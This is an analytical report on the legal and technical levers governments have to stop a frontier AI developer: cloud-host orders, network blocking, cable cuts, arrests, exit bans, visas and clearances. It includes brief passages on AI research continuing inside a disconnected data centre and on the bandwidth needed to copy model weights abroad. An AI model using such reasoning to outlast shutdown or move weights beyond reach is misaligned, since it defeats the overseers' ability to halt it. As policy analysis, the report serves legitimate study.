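Italy's data protection authority had less success with DeepSeek than with OpenAI, because DeepSeek was outside its reach. In January 2025 the Chinese companies behind DeepSeek told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The authority ordered them to stop processing Italians' data anyway. The app disappeared from Italian app stores, but people could still use the website. A frontier developer in its own country is in a position much more like OpenAI's than DeepSeek's, because it has staff and property there to lose.

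### Orders to cloud hosts

If a developer refused to switch off a model, the government could turn to the firms that own the machines. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own cloud platforms, so each could stop offering it. A host could do far more harm by shutting down the machines the developer rents, because this would stop research as well as customer service. Its technicians could do this remotely.

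BIS could send a host the same kind of letter it sent Anthropic, but this would raise the same doubts about whether access is an export. Officials could instead use IEEPA, which the Treasury already uses to restrict some cloud services to Russia. However, IEEPA requires a foreign interest and contains the exception for informational materials. Neither export-control law nor IEEPA clearly lets officials make an American host drop an American customer that serves only Americans.

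Hosts have sometimes acted without a legal order. In December 2010 Amazon stopped hosting WikiLeaks, which was publishing secret American diplomatic cables, after Senator Joe Lieberman's staff contacted the company. Amazon said WikiLeaks had broken its terms of service. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon dropped the social network Parler on about a day's notice. Parler was offline for about five weeks, although it needed only a tiny fraction of the computing power that a frontier AI developer uses. A frontier developer dropped by its host would have to find hundreds of thousands of available chips while demand exceeds supply.

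The Supreme Court ruled in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024) that officials may not coerce private firms into punishing speech on the government's behalf. A developer could rely on that ruling, but it would have to prove coercion, which is difficult if the host says the decision was its own. A host that has invested heavily in a developer may still not side with it, since Amazon's report started the June shutdown.

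### Blocking by internet providers

A state that cannot act through the company or its hosts can order internet providers to stop carrying the company's traffic. The three common methods differ mainly in how easily people can get around them and how many other services they disrupt.

- **By name.** Before a browser can open a website, it has to look up the numerical address that goes with the site's name. The provider can make its own lookup service return nothing. This is cheap and precise, but a user can switch to another lookup service in a minute or two.
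- **By address.** The provider's routers discard everything sent to the site's numerical addresses. Changing the lookup service no longer helps. But thousands of unrelated websites may share one address, and the company can move to new ones.
- **By route.** Networks constantly tell each other which addresses they can reach. A provider can withdraw that information or replace it with a false route. In February 2008 Pakistan's main telecoms company tried to block YouTube inside the country this way. The false route spread to other networks, and YouTube became unreachable in much of the world for about two hours.

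A virtual private network (VPN), which sends traffic through an encrypted connection to a server elsewhere, gets around all of these as long as the provider lets the VPN through. Individual users would turn to VPNs, as Italians did, but banks and hospitals are unlikely to build their systems on a service their government has blocked.

Brazil's block of the social network X is the clearest recent test of a network block against a company that refused to cooperate. On 30 August 2024 a Supreme Court judge, Alexandre de Moraes, ordered the block after X failed to name a legal representative in the country. The telecoms regulator had to notify around 20,000 internet providers. Starlink, the satellite internet service owned by X's owner, Elon Musk, at first refused to block X, then complied. On 18 September X became available again to many Brazilians because it had started routing its traffic through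 Cloudflare, whose addresses many other sites share. The regulator got Cloudflare to separate X's traffic, and providers could then block it again. X eventually complied with the court's demands, and service resumed on 8 October.

A frontier developer would be harder to block by name, because many of its customers reach its models through the large cloud platforms, and blocking those would disrupt much of the economy. But the government where the data centers are could order the few networks connected to them to drop the traffic, which would cut off customers in every country. Brazil could only stop its own residents from reaching machines abroad.

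American law gives the president a clear power to cut wired network access only during a war or the threat of one. Under section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, he can proclaim a state or threat of war involving the United States and then close any facility for wire communication, or place it under a federal department's control, with compensation to the owner. For radio, which includes satellite links, a national emergency is enough. Congress added the power over wires in January 1942, and no president has used it to shut down an internet service. Cables and exchange points probably count as facilities for wire communication. A building full of AI chips may not, though closing its cables would have much the same effect. Judges would probably be slow to question a president's claim that there was a threat of war.

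### Cutting the cables, and shutting down a country

Governments have cut off whole populations from the internet. The digital rights group Access Now counted 296 internet shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024, a record at the time. The Taliban disconnected nearly all of Afghanistan for about two days from 29 September 2025, which grounded flights and disrupted banks. Iran cut off most of its people on 8 January 2026, during mass protests.

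Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPN services, estimated that government internet shutdowns cost about $7.7 billion in 2024 and $19.7 billion in 2025, with Russia accounting for more than half of the second figure. These estimates are rough and depend on the size of each country's digital economy. The United States would not shut down its internet to stop one company, because the cost would be too high. The American digital economy produced about $2.6 trillion in 2022, so by a similar calculation, stopping all of it would cost around $7 billion a day.

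Disconnecting a single company's data centers would be far cheaper. A large site usually has fibre cables from several carriers, and those carriers or the landlord can unplug them where they enter the building. They would have to cut every one, because text takes up very little capacity. Suppose a developer handles 100 million tokens (fragments of words) a second at four bytes each. That is

100 million × 4 bytes × 8 bits per byte = 3.2 gigabits per second.

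Even if formatting and encryption increased this traffic tenfold, one 100-gigabit connection could carry it all. The same connection could send two terabytes of model weights abroad in less than three minutes. A satellite terminal uploading 30 megabits a second would take about six days to send them.

Connections between sites need much more capacity. If two data centers were training one model together and exchanged two terabytes of updates every minute, each would have to send about 270 gigabits a second, roughly 9,000 times what the satellite terminal can upload. Cutting the cables would therefore end joint training immediately, and satellites could not replace them. Facebook lost such connections on 4 October 2021, when a faulty command disconnected the network linking its data centers. Its services were unavailable for about six hours, and its engineers lost many of the tools they needed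 to repair the fault.

### What keeps running

| Measure | Who has to act | Outside customers | Work inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order to the developer | The developer | Lose the model if the developer obeys | Continues, unless the order forbids it |
| Cloud platforms stop selling the model | Amazon, Google, Microsoft | Only those platforms' customers lose it | Continues |
| Hosts shut down rented machines | The hosts or landlords | Lose most services | Stops at those sites |
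| Providers block names or addresses | Thousands of providers | Most lose access; some use VPNs | Continues on private connections |
| Carriers disconnect the data centers | A few carriers at each site | Lose all services | Running jobs continue, but sites cannot work together |

Most of these measures affect a developer's customers and revenue but leave much of its research alone. The June order barred foreign employees from the two models, which affected some research, but American staff could still use them and Anthropic could still train new ones. Revenue from the older models also continued. If a government blocked every model, Anthropic's cash would still carry it through a few weeks without sales, though its customers might not return.

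Losing customers can help a company's research by freeing chips for other work. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least two thirds of Anthropic's compute spending already goes to research and internal use, so moving the rest there would give its researchers up to 50% more compute. A government worried about rapid AI progress inside the company could make the problem worse by cutting off only its customers.

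Disconnecting a whole site from the network does more, because researchers usually start and supervise their work from offices elsewhere and would have to travel to the data center. A training run already under way would continue until it failed or finished. If AI systems did most of the research, they could keep working inside a disconnected building as long as they had power and needed nothing from outside.

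Officials also know much less about a model that only the company's own staff use. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and used to sit on OpenAI's board, told Axios that the government should stop treating public release as the main safety checkpoint. She suggested regularly assessing the most capable models inside each company, for example every quarter. Without assessments like these, officials might not know which model to name in an order.

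## Arrest, exit bans and pressure on executives

The June letter to Anthropic was backed by a criminal penalty of up to 20 years in prison, which can apply only to individuals. Carrying out such a threat takes few people. Two officers can arrest a chief executive, and one border guard can turn a researcher back at an airport.

The rules differ a great deal between countries. The European Union has no single criminal procedure, so the table uses France as its example.

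| Power | United States | France | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of a home or office | A judge must find probable cause to expect evidence of a crime there, which can take only hours. The owner can challenge the search afterwards. | An investigating judge can order it; police need no judge just after a crime. A suspect can later ask a court to annul it. | A senior police officer signs the warrant, and no judge reviews it. |
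| Arrest | Probable cause. The suspect usually sees a judge within a day or two. | Plausible reasons to suspect a crime that carries a prison sentence. Police may hold the suspect for 24 hours, or up to 96 in organised-crime cases with a judge's approval. | Police may hold some suspects for up to 37 days before prosecutors must approve or refuse a formal arrest. |
| Travel limits on a suspect | A judge can make them a condition of release, and the suspect can quickly ask for a review. | A judge can impose them, and the suspect can appeal. | They apply to criminal suspects automatically. |
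| Travel limits without a charge | The State Department can revoke a passport if the holder's activities abroad are likely to seriously damage national security or foreign policy. The holder can ask for a hearing afterwards. | The interior ministry can stop citizens it suspects of leaving to join terrorists. They can go to an administrative court. | Central government departments can bar anyone who may endanger national security or interests. Citizens can seek a review, but rarely win one on these grounds. |

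### Search, arrest and bail

Police get closest to the model itself through a search. Federal rules let American officers seize or copy whole storage devices and search them later, with no fixed deadline for returning them. If prosecutors alleged that a company had sent its weights abroad without a licence, they might persuade a judge to let officers copy the weights as evidence. But the warrant would not entitle another department to run the model. The weights might also be encrypted, and American courts disagree about whether a suspect has to give up a password.

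An arrest in the United States requires an investigator's sworn statement, a prosecutor and a judge. Prosecutors then have 30 days to obtain an indictment from a grand jury, a panel of 16 to 23 citizens, at least 12 of whom must agree. Grand juries nearly always indict, though in August 2025 one in Washington refused to indict a man who had thrown a sandwich at a federal officer.

Probable cause is a much lower standard than the proof needed for a conviction, so a weak case can still lead to an arrest. To convict an executive for ignoring the June letter, prosecutors would have had to show that he knew he was breaking the law. An executive whose lawyers had told him that answering a prompt is not an export would have had a good defence, but he would have raised it only after his arrest.

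Bail terms may harm an AI company more than the arrest itself. When Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was released on a $250 million bond in December 2022, he had to surrender his passport and live at his parents' house. The judge later barred him from using encrypted messaging apps and from contacting current and former employees without a lawyer present. An AI company's chief executive on similar terms could go home but could not talk to his own staff without a lawyer, because they would be the witnesses. The judge jailed Bankman-Fried in August 2023 after finding that he had probably tried to tamper with witnesses.

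A government can still have an executive arrested after they leave the country. A European arrest warrant lets one EU state obtain a suspect from another, normally within 60 days. The United States has extradition treaties with every EU member and many other countries. In December 2018, Canada arrested Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, at the request of the United States while she was changing planes in Vancouver. She spent almost three years there on bail.

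### Detention and passport loss without a charge

American law has no general exit ban, but revoking a passport comes close, since a citizen normally needs one to leave lawfully. The Supreme Court upheld passport revocation in *Haig v. Agee* (1981), a case about a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. Revocation works badly on someone who has already left. In June 2013 the State Department revoked the passport of Edward Snowden, who had leaked National Security Agency documents, but he still flew from Hong Kong to Moscow, where the revocation helped to strand him.

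A federal judge can also order the arrest of an uncharged witness who might not answer a subpoena. In 2003 the FBI arrested Abdullah al-Kidd, an American, at an airport on such a warrant. It held him for 16 days, and prosecutors neither charged him nor called him to testify. In *Ashcroft v. al-Kidd* (2011) the Supreme Court held that officials' hidden motives do not make an arrest on a valid warrant unconstitutional. This ruling would help a government that wanted to question some of an AI company's engineers and frighten the others, though the judge must release a witness whose testimony lawyers can record in a deposition.

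Chinese authorities have far wider powers to detain people without charge. In national security cases, police may hold a suspect for up to six months at a place they choose, and may refuse him a lawyer. Anti-corruption investigators have a separate power to detain people, including business people suspected of bribing officials. Bao Fan, one of China's best-known technology bankers, disappeared in February 2023. His firm first said it could not reach him, then that he was cooperating with an investigation. The press reported his release in August 2025.

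### China's limits on AI staff

China has long required nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state firms to get permission for foreign travel. By May 2026 officials had extended this requirement to people at private AI companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, according to *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times. Officials choose individuals by how important they think each person is to the country, not only by seniority or employer. Those affected include founders, researchers and executives. Some engineers previously had to report their trips but did not need approval.

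Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported that by late September the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives also needed approval, even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to every listed person's family, and officials planned to add more names. Both reports rest on anonymous sources, and the industry ministry did not respond to either. Neither describes an outright ban, but a researcher whose family has to stay behind has a strong reason to come back, so the government takes less risk when it approves a trip.

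China's new rules on formal exit bans took effect on 15 September. The government can now bar people from leaving if they break the rules on importing or exporting technology and the breach endangers industrial or technological security, according to Associated Press' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). It can also keep people who commit crimes overseas that endanger national security in China for six months to three years after they return. Human Rights Watch objects in *China* (2026) that the new rules give officials more discretion to bar people arbitrarily, in violation of the internationally protected right to leave a country.

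In October China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including the weights of some of the largest and best models, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. Deploying a covered model abroad would count as an export, although open-source technology would be exempt. If Beijing adopts the proposal, an engineer who put a covered model on a foreign server without a licence could face an exit ban as well as the usual penalties.

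### Manus

The best-documented exit ban on AI founders involves Manus, which makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. Manus started in China, moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore, and agreed in December 2025 to sell itself to Meta for about $2 billion. In March 2026 China's economic planning agency summoned the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, citing the Financial Times, reports that officials questioned them about possible breaches of foreign investment rules and told them they could not leave the country. Nobody had charged them. Mint's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country*, citing Reuters, adds that they could still travel within China, but Reuters could not verify the Financial Times account.

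On 27 April the agency announced that the deal had to be undone. Manus resumed independent operations under its founding team on 1 September, according to *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Both founders appeared at a product launch in Singapore later that month, so the ban has evidently ended or allows some travel. In October the company raised more than $500 million. Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* noted that earlier press reports had put its value at $4 billion, twice what Meta had offered.

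Beijing got the sale cancelled even though Manus was based in another country, but the exit ban worked only because the two founders came to Beijing. It is hard to tell how much the ban contributed, because Manus still had affiliates registered in China and both companies had other reasons to obey the order to cancel. But while officials were deciding, the ban kept the two people Meta most needed from going abroad to work for it. Officials did not have to take over the company or its product, and Manus has since begun building products for the Chinese market.

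### Pavel Durov and Telegram

Pavel Durov founded the messaging service Telegram and runs it from Dubai. French police arrested him on 24 August 2024, when his private jet landed at Le Bourget airport near Paris. He has French citizenship, among others. Police held him for almost the maximum time, and investigating judges charged him four days after his arrest.

The charges rest on the claim that Telegram moderated its content too little and refused to cooperate with the authorities, which would make Durov an accomplice to crimes such as drug trafficking, fraud and the distribution of child abuse images. The most serious charge, complicity in running a platform for illegal transactions by an organised group, carries up to ten years in prison. The judges set bail at €5 million, ordered him to report to the police twice a week, and barred him from leaving France.

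Telegram kept running throughout, but it changed some of its practices within weeks. In September 2024 it rewrote its terms to say it would give authorities the phone numbers and IP addresses of users who broke its rules, if it received a valid legal request. Its privacy policy had previously mentioned such disclosures only for terrorism suspects. It also removed a feature for finding nearby strangers, which Durov said bots and scammers had abused. In December it joined the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that helps platforms detect child abuse images.

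Telegram's own figures support the view that the arrest mattered. In the first nine months of 2024, the company met 14 American requests for user data, covering 108 people. By the end of the year it had met 900, covering 2,253 people. Durov said that little had changed, because Telegram had been able to disclose such data since 2018 and more European authorities had started sending their requests to the right place. That might explain part of the increase in Europe, but it is unlikely to explain a more than sixtyfold increase in the United States within three months.

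The judges gradually relaxed Durov's travel limits and in November 2025 let him leave France freely, according to Point.md's *Pavel Durov a fost din nou audiat la Paris*, which relays a German broadcaster. But the Paris prosecutor said in May 2026 that he was still under judicial supervision. Both could be true if the judges kept some lighter conditions. On 8 July they questioned him for more than six hours, and his lawyers then said they had filed complaints in French and European courts, as RIA Novosti's *Павла Дурова шесть часов допрашивали во Франции, пишут СМИ* (2026) reported. There had been no trial almost two years after the arrest, and the inquiry was still open at the end of July, according to RIA Novosti's *Адвокат Дурова ответил на вопрос о расследовании дела во Франции* (2026).

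France therefore got most of what it was going to get in the first few months, without a conviction, from a company whose servers and offices were largely outside France.

### What detaining a few people obtains

Pressure on individuals works best when the government wants something simple that the company can do at once. In September 2021 Russian agents came to the home of Google's top executive in Moscow and gave her 24 hours to get an opposition voting app removed or go to prison, according to a later Washington Post investigation. Google moved her to a hotel, where the agents found her again. The app disappeared from Google's Russian store within hours. Switching off a model is also simple, so an arrest, or a credible threat of one, would probably have worked on Anthropic in June if the letter had failed.

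A government can also put pressure on executives without arresting them. Jack Ma, Alibaba's co-founder, criticised Chinese financial regulators in October 2020. Days later the authorities stopped the share sale of Ant Group, the payments company he controlled, and he disappeared from public view for almost three months. Dan Wang and Julian Gewirtz compare his treatment with Washington's treatment of Anthropic in a June 2026 opinion article. They say that Alibaba has since lost around two thirds of its value, that venture capital funding in China has collapsed, and that people at Chinese AI laboratories still complain bitterly of state overreach. Some of the decline has other causes, including China's property slump. Few Chinese executives have publicly criticised a regulator since Ma did.

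Fear of arrest or travel limits can also drive people away. In August 2024 X closed its office in Brazil after a judge threatened to arrest its legal representative. This left Brazil with no representative to arrest and led to the block on the whole service. China's travel limits may push ambitious engineers to emigrate before they become important enough to be listed.

Detention is a poor way to make a company hand over its model or to keep a laboratory productive. A chief executive in custody could tell his staff to hand over the weights, but they might refuse, and the board could replace him. Research is even harder to compel, but it can be done. Stalin's police arrested the aircraft designer Andrei Tupolev in 1937, and he designed a successful bomber in a prison workshop. His jailers could hold him and his colleagues for years, and they could recognize a good aircraft. Officials who coerced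 AI researchers would have trouble telling whether a disappointing result was sabotage, because most experiments fail.

A company can also carry on without its leader. Samsung's de facto head, Lee Jae-yong, spent most of 2017 in custody on bribery charges, and Samsung Electronics made a record profit that year. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023 and named an interim chief executive the same day, while ChatGPT kept running. The main danger to the company was that more than 700 of its roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought him back, which it did within five days. An arrest that staff saw as unjust might provoke the same reaction, and a government that wanted to keep the laboratory working would have nobody to replace them.

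### Do a few people hold the knowledge and the permissions?

China's travel list is based on the assumption that a small number of people matter much more than the rest. Pay in the industry supports this, since Meta reportedly offered some AI researchers packages of more than $100 million in 2025. But those offers reflect how much a company will pay to get ahead of its rivals, not whether it could continue without one person. DeepSeek credited about 200 people on the paper describing its R1 model. OpenAI lost its chief scientist, chief technology officer and chief research officer during 2024, and later released much stronger models.

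Permissions are more concentrated. Only certain people can approve a release, copy weights or sign for a large payment. Anthropic said in 2025 that two people must authorise any access to its weights. In general, suppose *n* people hold a permission and any *k* of them can use it together. To force the action, the state must win over *k* of them. To block it, the state must stop all but *k* − 1 of them, which means detaining

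*n* − *k* + 1

people. With five holders and a rule of two, the state has to break two people to get the weights and detain four to keep the company from using them. With a rule of four, those numbers are reversed. A company that fears seizure will therefore require more approvals, and one that fears being paralysed by arrests will require fewer. Adding holders makes the company harder to paralyse, but gives the state more people to choose from when it is looking for someone who will give in. In the vote that the seven Anthropic founders share, where four can decide ordinary matters, both numbers are four.

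Holders in other countries would be harder to arrest, but American export law limits which foreigners may access weights. A founder detained in the United States could probably still vote through his lawyer, so it would be harder to block a vote by arresting him than the formula suggests.

If AI systems came to do most of the research, detaining the human researchers would matter less, because the knowledge would be in the weights, code and experiment records, which would still be on the company's machines after an arrest. The company would still need people to sign contracts, repair equipment and deal with suppliers, but they would be easier to replace than its best scientists.

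A laboratory where ten people supervise work that once took a thousand has fewer people to arrest, and detaining half of them would leave far less human oversight. Whether the research then stopped would depend on how the company had set up its systems. If they needed fresh human approval every day, detaining enough approvers would halt the research within a day. If they ran until somebody stopped them, the research would continue without the people who knew how to shut it down safely, and officials would have to cut the power. A government that wanted to rely on arrest would have to find out in advance which arrangement the company used, and could require daily approval before any dispute with the company arose.

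## Immigration status and security clearances of research staff

China's travel rules are meant to keep its AI researchers in the country. The American government, by contrast, controls researchers mainly by deciding which foreigners may enter, work and stay. It also decides who may see secret material, and a company needs some staff with this clearance to do classified work.

### How many researchers are foreign

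The leading AI companies don't publish how many of their staff are foreign nationals, so the available figures are indirect. Meta named 11 researchers when it launched its Superintelligence Lab in June 2025. All were immigrants and seven were born in China, according to *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025), a New York Times report carried by The Star.

The best academic sample dates from 2019. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) covers 675 researchers whose papers a leading AI conference accepted that year. Of those working at American institutions, 31% had taken their first degree in the United States, 27% in China, and 11% each in India and Europe. Of the 100 who had taken theirs in China, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, and 41 of them worked for companies.

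Many of these people have since become citizens or permanent residents, and visa powers do not apply to citizens. The Economic Innovation Group's *H-1B Workers are Critical for AI Dominance* estimates that people on H-1B visas make up 4.3% of the American AI workforce. The H-1B lets a company employ a skilled foreigner for three years, extendable to six. The estimate covers ordinary AI jobs as well as frontier research and excludes people on other visas, so the share of non-citizens at a frontier developer is probably much higher. Frontier developers are using the H-1B more. Anthropic's certified applications rose from 10 in the second quarter of fiscal 2025 to 59 a year later, and OpenAI's rose from 20 to 63, according to Business Today (2026).

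### Refusing, revoking and removing

A visa lets its holder travel to the border and ask to enter, while status, which officials grant separately, lets her stay and work. Courts almost never review a consular officer's refusal of a visa, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024). The State Department can also revoke a visa at any time. A holder who is abroad can't return from that day. A holder who is in the United States can usually keep working until her status runs out, unless immigration officers start removal proceedings.

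Deportation is slow because immigration judges have a backlog of millions of cases, but detention is fast. In March 2025 officers arrested Mahmoud Khalil, a permanent resident who had helped lead pro-Palestinian protests at Columbia University, after the secretary of state found that his presence harmed American foreign policy. A federal judge released him after more than three months. A researcher who is a permanent resident could face the same treatment, even though the export rules behind the June 2026 ban on Anthropic's foreign staff treat her like a citizen.

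The president can also suspend the entry of any class of foreigners whose arrival he finds harmful to American interests. In June 2025 Trump used this power against a single institution, barring new foreign students from entering the country to attend Harvard. A judge blocked the order the next day. An AI company could expect a similar court fight if the president barred its foreign recruits, but judges can do less about a series of individual visa refusals given without reasons.

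### The $100,000 fee

In September 2025 Trump used the same power over entry to impose a $100,000 payment on certain new H-1B petitions, mostly for workers outside the country. Renewals were exempt, as were most students already in the United States. The secretary of homeland security could also exempt a whole company if its hiring served the national interest, which gave officials a way to favour some employers.

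Judges have disagreed about whether the fee is lawful. In December 2025 a federal judge in Washington upheld it as a use of the president's power over entry, according to the immigration law firm Fragomen. In June 2026 a judge in Massachusetts struck it down as an unlawful tax in a case brought by 20 states. The federal appeals court in Boston declined to suspend that ruling but did not decide whether the fee was lawful, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. In September Trump extended the fee for another year. On 30 September a judge in California also blocked it because the agencies had skipped the required rulemaking, and the government appealed.

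The $100,000 H-1B fee is not in force, but the immigration service has announced that it will collect it if the court orders are lifted, according to National Law Review's *Federal Court Issues New Order Blocking Agency Implementation of $100,000 H-1B Fee*. Employers can pay extra to have a petition handled within 15 working days, but some petitions stayed pending longer even without the $100,000 fee. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* reported that approvals began to arrive after a law firm publicised plans for a lawsuit. Officials may not have delayed the petitions on purpose, but an agency that has lost in court can still get part of what it wanted by processing petitions slowly.

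The fee would do little harm to a frontier developer. If it had applied to all 59 of Anthropic's certified applications in that quarter, at one worker each, the bill would have been $5.9 million. The fee would matter much more to a university or a small startup. The most distinguished researchers can often avoid the H-1B by using the O-1 visa for people of extraordinary ability, which has no annual cap and no six-year limit.

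### Blocking the path to a green card

On 8 October 2026 the Labor Department suspended Microsoft, Adobe and six IT services firms from PERM, the process by which an employer shows it could not find a qualified American for a job. PERM is the first step towards most employment-based green cards. Labor Secretary Keith Sonderling cited alleged fraud, according to The Korea Times' *US suspends Microsoft, major IT firms from key green card program* (2026). Vice President JD Vance accused Microsoft of replacing laid-off Americans with foreigners. Microsoft replied that about 80% of its roughly 6,000 H-1B applications in the last fiscal year were for existing employees.

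The department needed only an investigation to act, and it could choose which employers to name. Under its rules, an initial suspension can last 180 days, and officials can extend it until the investigation or a trial ends, according to MundoNow's *Microsoft H-1B Visas* (2026). Existing visas remain valid, but many workers can stay beyond the H-1B's six-year limit only if their employer has already begun the green card process. An engineer in her fifth year whose employer hasn't filed may therefore have to leave in about a year.

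Indian researchers are especially exposed because annual green card limits by country of birth create long queues. Georgetown's CSET cites an older estimate that an Indian with an AI doctorate would wait about 50 years. Top scientists can avoid PERM labor certification through green card categories for outstanding researchers, so suspending PERM mostly affects the engineers who work with them.

### Security clearances

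A security clearance is a government decision that a person may see classified information. For most defence contractors, an agency of the Department of War investigates applicants and decides their cases under 13 guidelines, which cover matters such as debts, drug use and foreign ties. Normally, only citizens can hold a clearance. The company also needs a clearance of its own, and its most senior manager must hold a personal clearance at the same level. Suspending the chief executive's clearance could therefore end the company's classified work unless the company replaced that person or the government accepted another arrangement.

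Courts seldom second-guess clearance decisions because of *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan, a labourer at a submarine base, lost his job after the navy refused him a clearance over his criminal record and past drinking. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to three, that the board that hears federal workers' appeals could not examine the navy's reasons. The Court treated a clearance decision as a prediction about whether someone might reveal secrets, and left that prediction to the executive branch unless Congress provided otherwise. Nobody has a right to a clearance, so an agency may refuse one when in doubt. Judges still disagree about whether they can hear a claim that a revocation violated the Constitution.

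In 2025 Trump used clearances to punish employers. His orders against four law firms, Perkins Coie, Jenner & Block, WilmerHale and Susman Godfrey, suspended their lawyers' clearances and restricted their access to federal buildings. The orders also required government contractors to disclose any business with the firms, which put the firms' other clients at risk. District judges struck down all four orders as unconstitutional. Perkins Coie sued in March, five days after its order, and won in May, but its lawyers' clearances stayed suspended in the meantime because the judge's first temporary order did not cover them.

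Nine other firms made deals with the White House instead, promising a combined $940 million in free legal work, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Drops Court Fight Against Law Firms Targeted in Orders*. So more firms gave in to the threat of an order than to an order itself.

The Justice Department dropped its appeals in March 2026, then reversed itself within a day. At the hearing on 14 May, its lawyer argued that judges cannot review a revocation even if the president's reason was race, religion or a refusal to pay a $1 million bribe, according to Law360's *Perkins Coie LLP v. DOJ, et al*. The firms' lawyer, Paul Clement, answered that the orders had suspended every member's clearance with no individual review, including those of people about to serve as military reserve officers, The Texas Lawbook reported. *Egan* concerned a judgment about one man, and an order against an AI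 company's whole workforce would be much harder to present as that kind of judgment. Officials who suspended the same clearances one at a time, with a file on each person, would have a stronger legal case.

Trump treated the cybersecurity company SentinelOne similarly in April 2025. It employed Chris Krebs, who had led the federal cybersecurity agency and had contradicted Trump's claims of fraud in the 2020 election. Trump revoked Krebs's clearance and suspended those of his colleagues at SentinelOne. The company said that fewer than ten employees held clearances and that it expected no material effect on its business, but its shares fell about 7% the next day. Krebs resigned a week later. SentinelOne did not sue, so no judge ruled on whether the government could punish a company for employing a particular person.

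Losing clearances would do less harm to a frontier developer than to a traditional defence contractor. Anthropic, for example, could still serve ordinary customers and train new models. But it would lose classified contracts and perhaps government warnings about foreign spies trying to steal its model weights.

### Qian Xuesen

The United States once used its powers over both immigration status and security clearances against a scientist, Qian Xuesen, and lost him to a rival country. Qian came from China in 1935, studied at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the California Institute of Technology, and helped found the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. He advised the American military on rockets during the Second World War. In 1950 the government revoked his clearance because it suspected he had been a Communist in the 1930s, which he denied.

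Qian could no longer do much of his research, so he decided to return to China. Officials stopped him from leaving, seized his papers and detained him for about two weeks. The immigration service then ordered his deportation, while other officials insisted on keeping him in the country because of what he knew. He spent five years under surveillance, unable to leave the Los Angeles area without permission, while his knowledge of secret projects became less current. In 1955 the United States let him go after negotiations with China that also secured the release of American airmen.

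China put Qian in charge of its new missile research organisation in 1956, and launched its first ballistic missile in 1960 and its first satellite in 1970. Soviet engineers supplied designs and training in the early years, so China would probably have built missiles without him, though perhaps more slowly. The five-year delay could make Qian's secrets out of date, but he could still train engineers and organise a large research programme.

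Expelling an AI researcher today would carry a similar risk, and the researcher could join another laboratory immediately. Yang Zhilin left the United States voluntarily after his doctorate and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Sheehan and Zhuang found that only ten of the 100 Chinese-educated researchers they studied had moved to Chinese institutions, but those ten included two founders and two leaders at large technology companies.

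### How soon a company would notice

The table estimates how long each power would take to impair research at a company that officials singled out.

| Power | Delay before effect | Effect on domestic rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Revoking the visas of staff who are abroad | Same day for those people | They may hire the affected staff for foreign offices |
| Detaining staff for removal | Days | Foreign staff everywhere may become afraid to travel or speak out |
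| Refusing H-1B renewals | Weeks for the first staff, months for a serious loss | They can hire the people affected |
| Suspending PERM | About a year or more for existing staff, sooner for recruiting | They gain an advantage in recruiting |
| Charging a high fee for new H-1Bs | Months | They pay it too, unless officials exempt them |
| Suspending clearances | Same day, for classified work only | They may take over the contracts |

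If H-1B approvals last three years and their expiry dates are spread evenly, about one in 36 comes up for renewal each month. If officials refused all of a company's renewals, it would lose just under 3% of its H-1B staff a month, or about a third in a year. Slow processing would take longer to remove staff than refusal, since a worker who applies in time can generally keep working for up to 240 days while the application is pending.

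Replacing the lost staff could take longer. Employers usually enter the H-1B lottery in March for workers who start in October, and most entries lose. Hiring someone already in the country is faster but still depends on officials. When Google hired part of the startup Windsurf's staff in July 2025, most started within a day, but some waited weeks for visa transfers, according to The Information.

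A measure against one company could help its rivals in the first months, because its foreign staff would look for a safer employer. The rivals would suffer too if researchers or students concluded that any company might be targeted next. The Economic Innovation Group reports that 70% of full-time graduate students in AI-related fields at American universities come from abroad, so a general crackdown would shrink the pool from which every frontier developer recruits. Companies could respond by hiring overseas. Alphabet, Google's parent, has already moved to expand in India, according to Gulf News' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order* (2026).

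### If AI does more of the research

AI that automates research would reduce a company's dependence on these people, though perhaps not at first. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work that 1,000 researchers used to do, and that the remaining 20% still needs people. The company could match its old output with 200 researchers. If it kept all 1,000 and had enough compute, it could produce five times as much:

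1,000 ÷ 0.2 = 5,000 researchers' worth of work.

If the government then removed 300 foreign researchers, the company would produce 3.5 times its old output, but 30% less than a rival that had kept its whole staff. The absolute loss would be larger than before automation, because each researcher would now direct five times as much work.

This assumes that the number of researchers limits the company's research. If the company had only enough compute to keep 600 researchers fully occupied, losing 300 would slow its research very little. But the people it lost might include those with the best judgment about which experiments to run, and a headcount would not capture that loss.

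The evidence so far concerns junior work. Palazzolo's *OpenAI Researcher Says GPT-5.6 is Better at AI Research* reports an OpenAI researcher's 2026 claim that the model was better at AI research than most human interns. This is a developer's opinion of its own product, but if it is right, AI will first replace recent graduates, many of whom are on temporary visas. Senior researchers, whom it would replace last, are more likely to have green cards or citizenship. A company that needed only 200 people could probably recruit citizens for every post, and the government could then no longer use visa powers over its research staff.

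## Bank accounts, payments and sanctions

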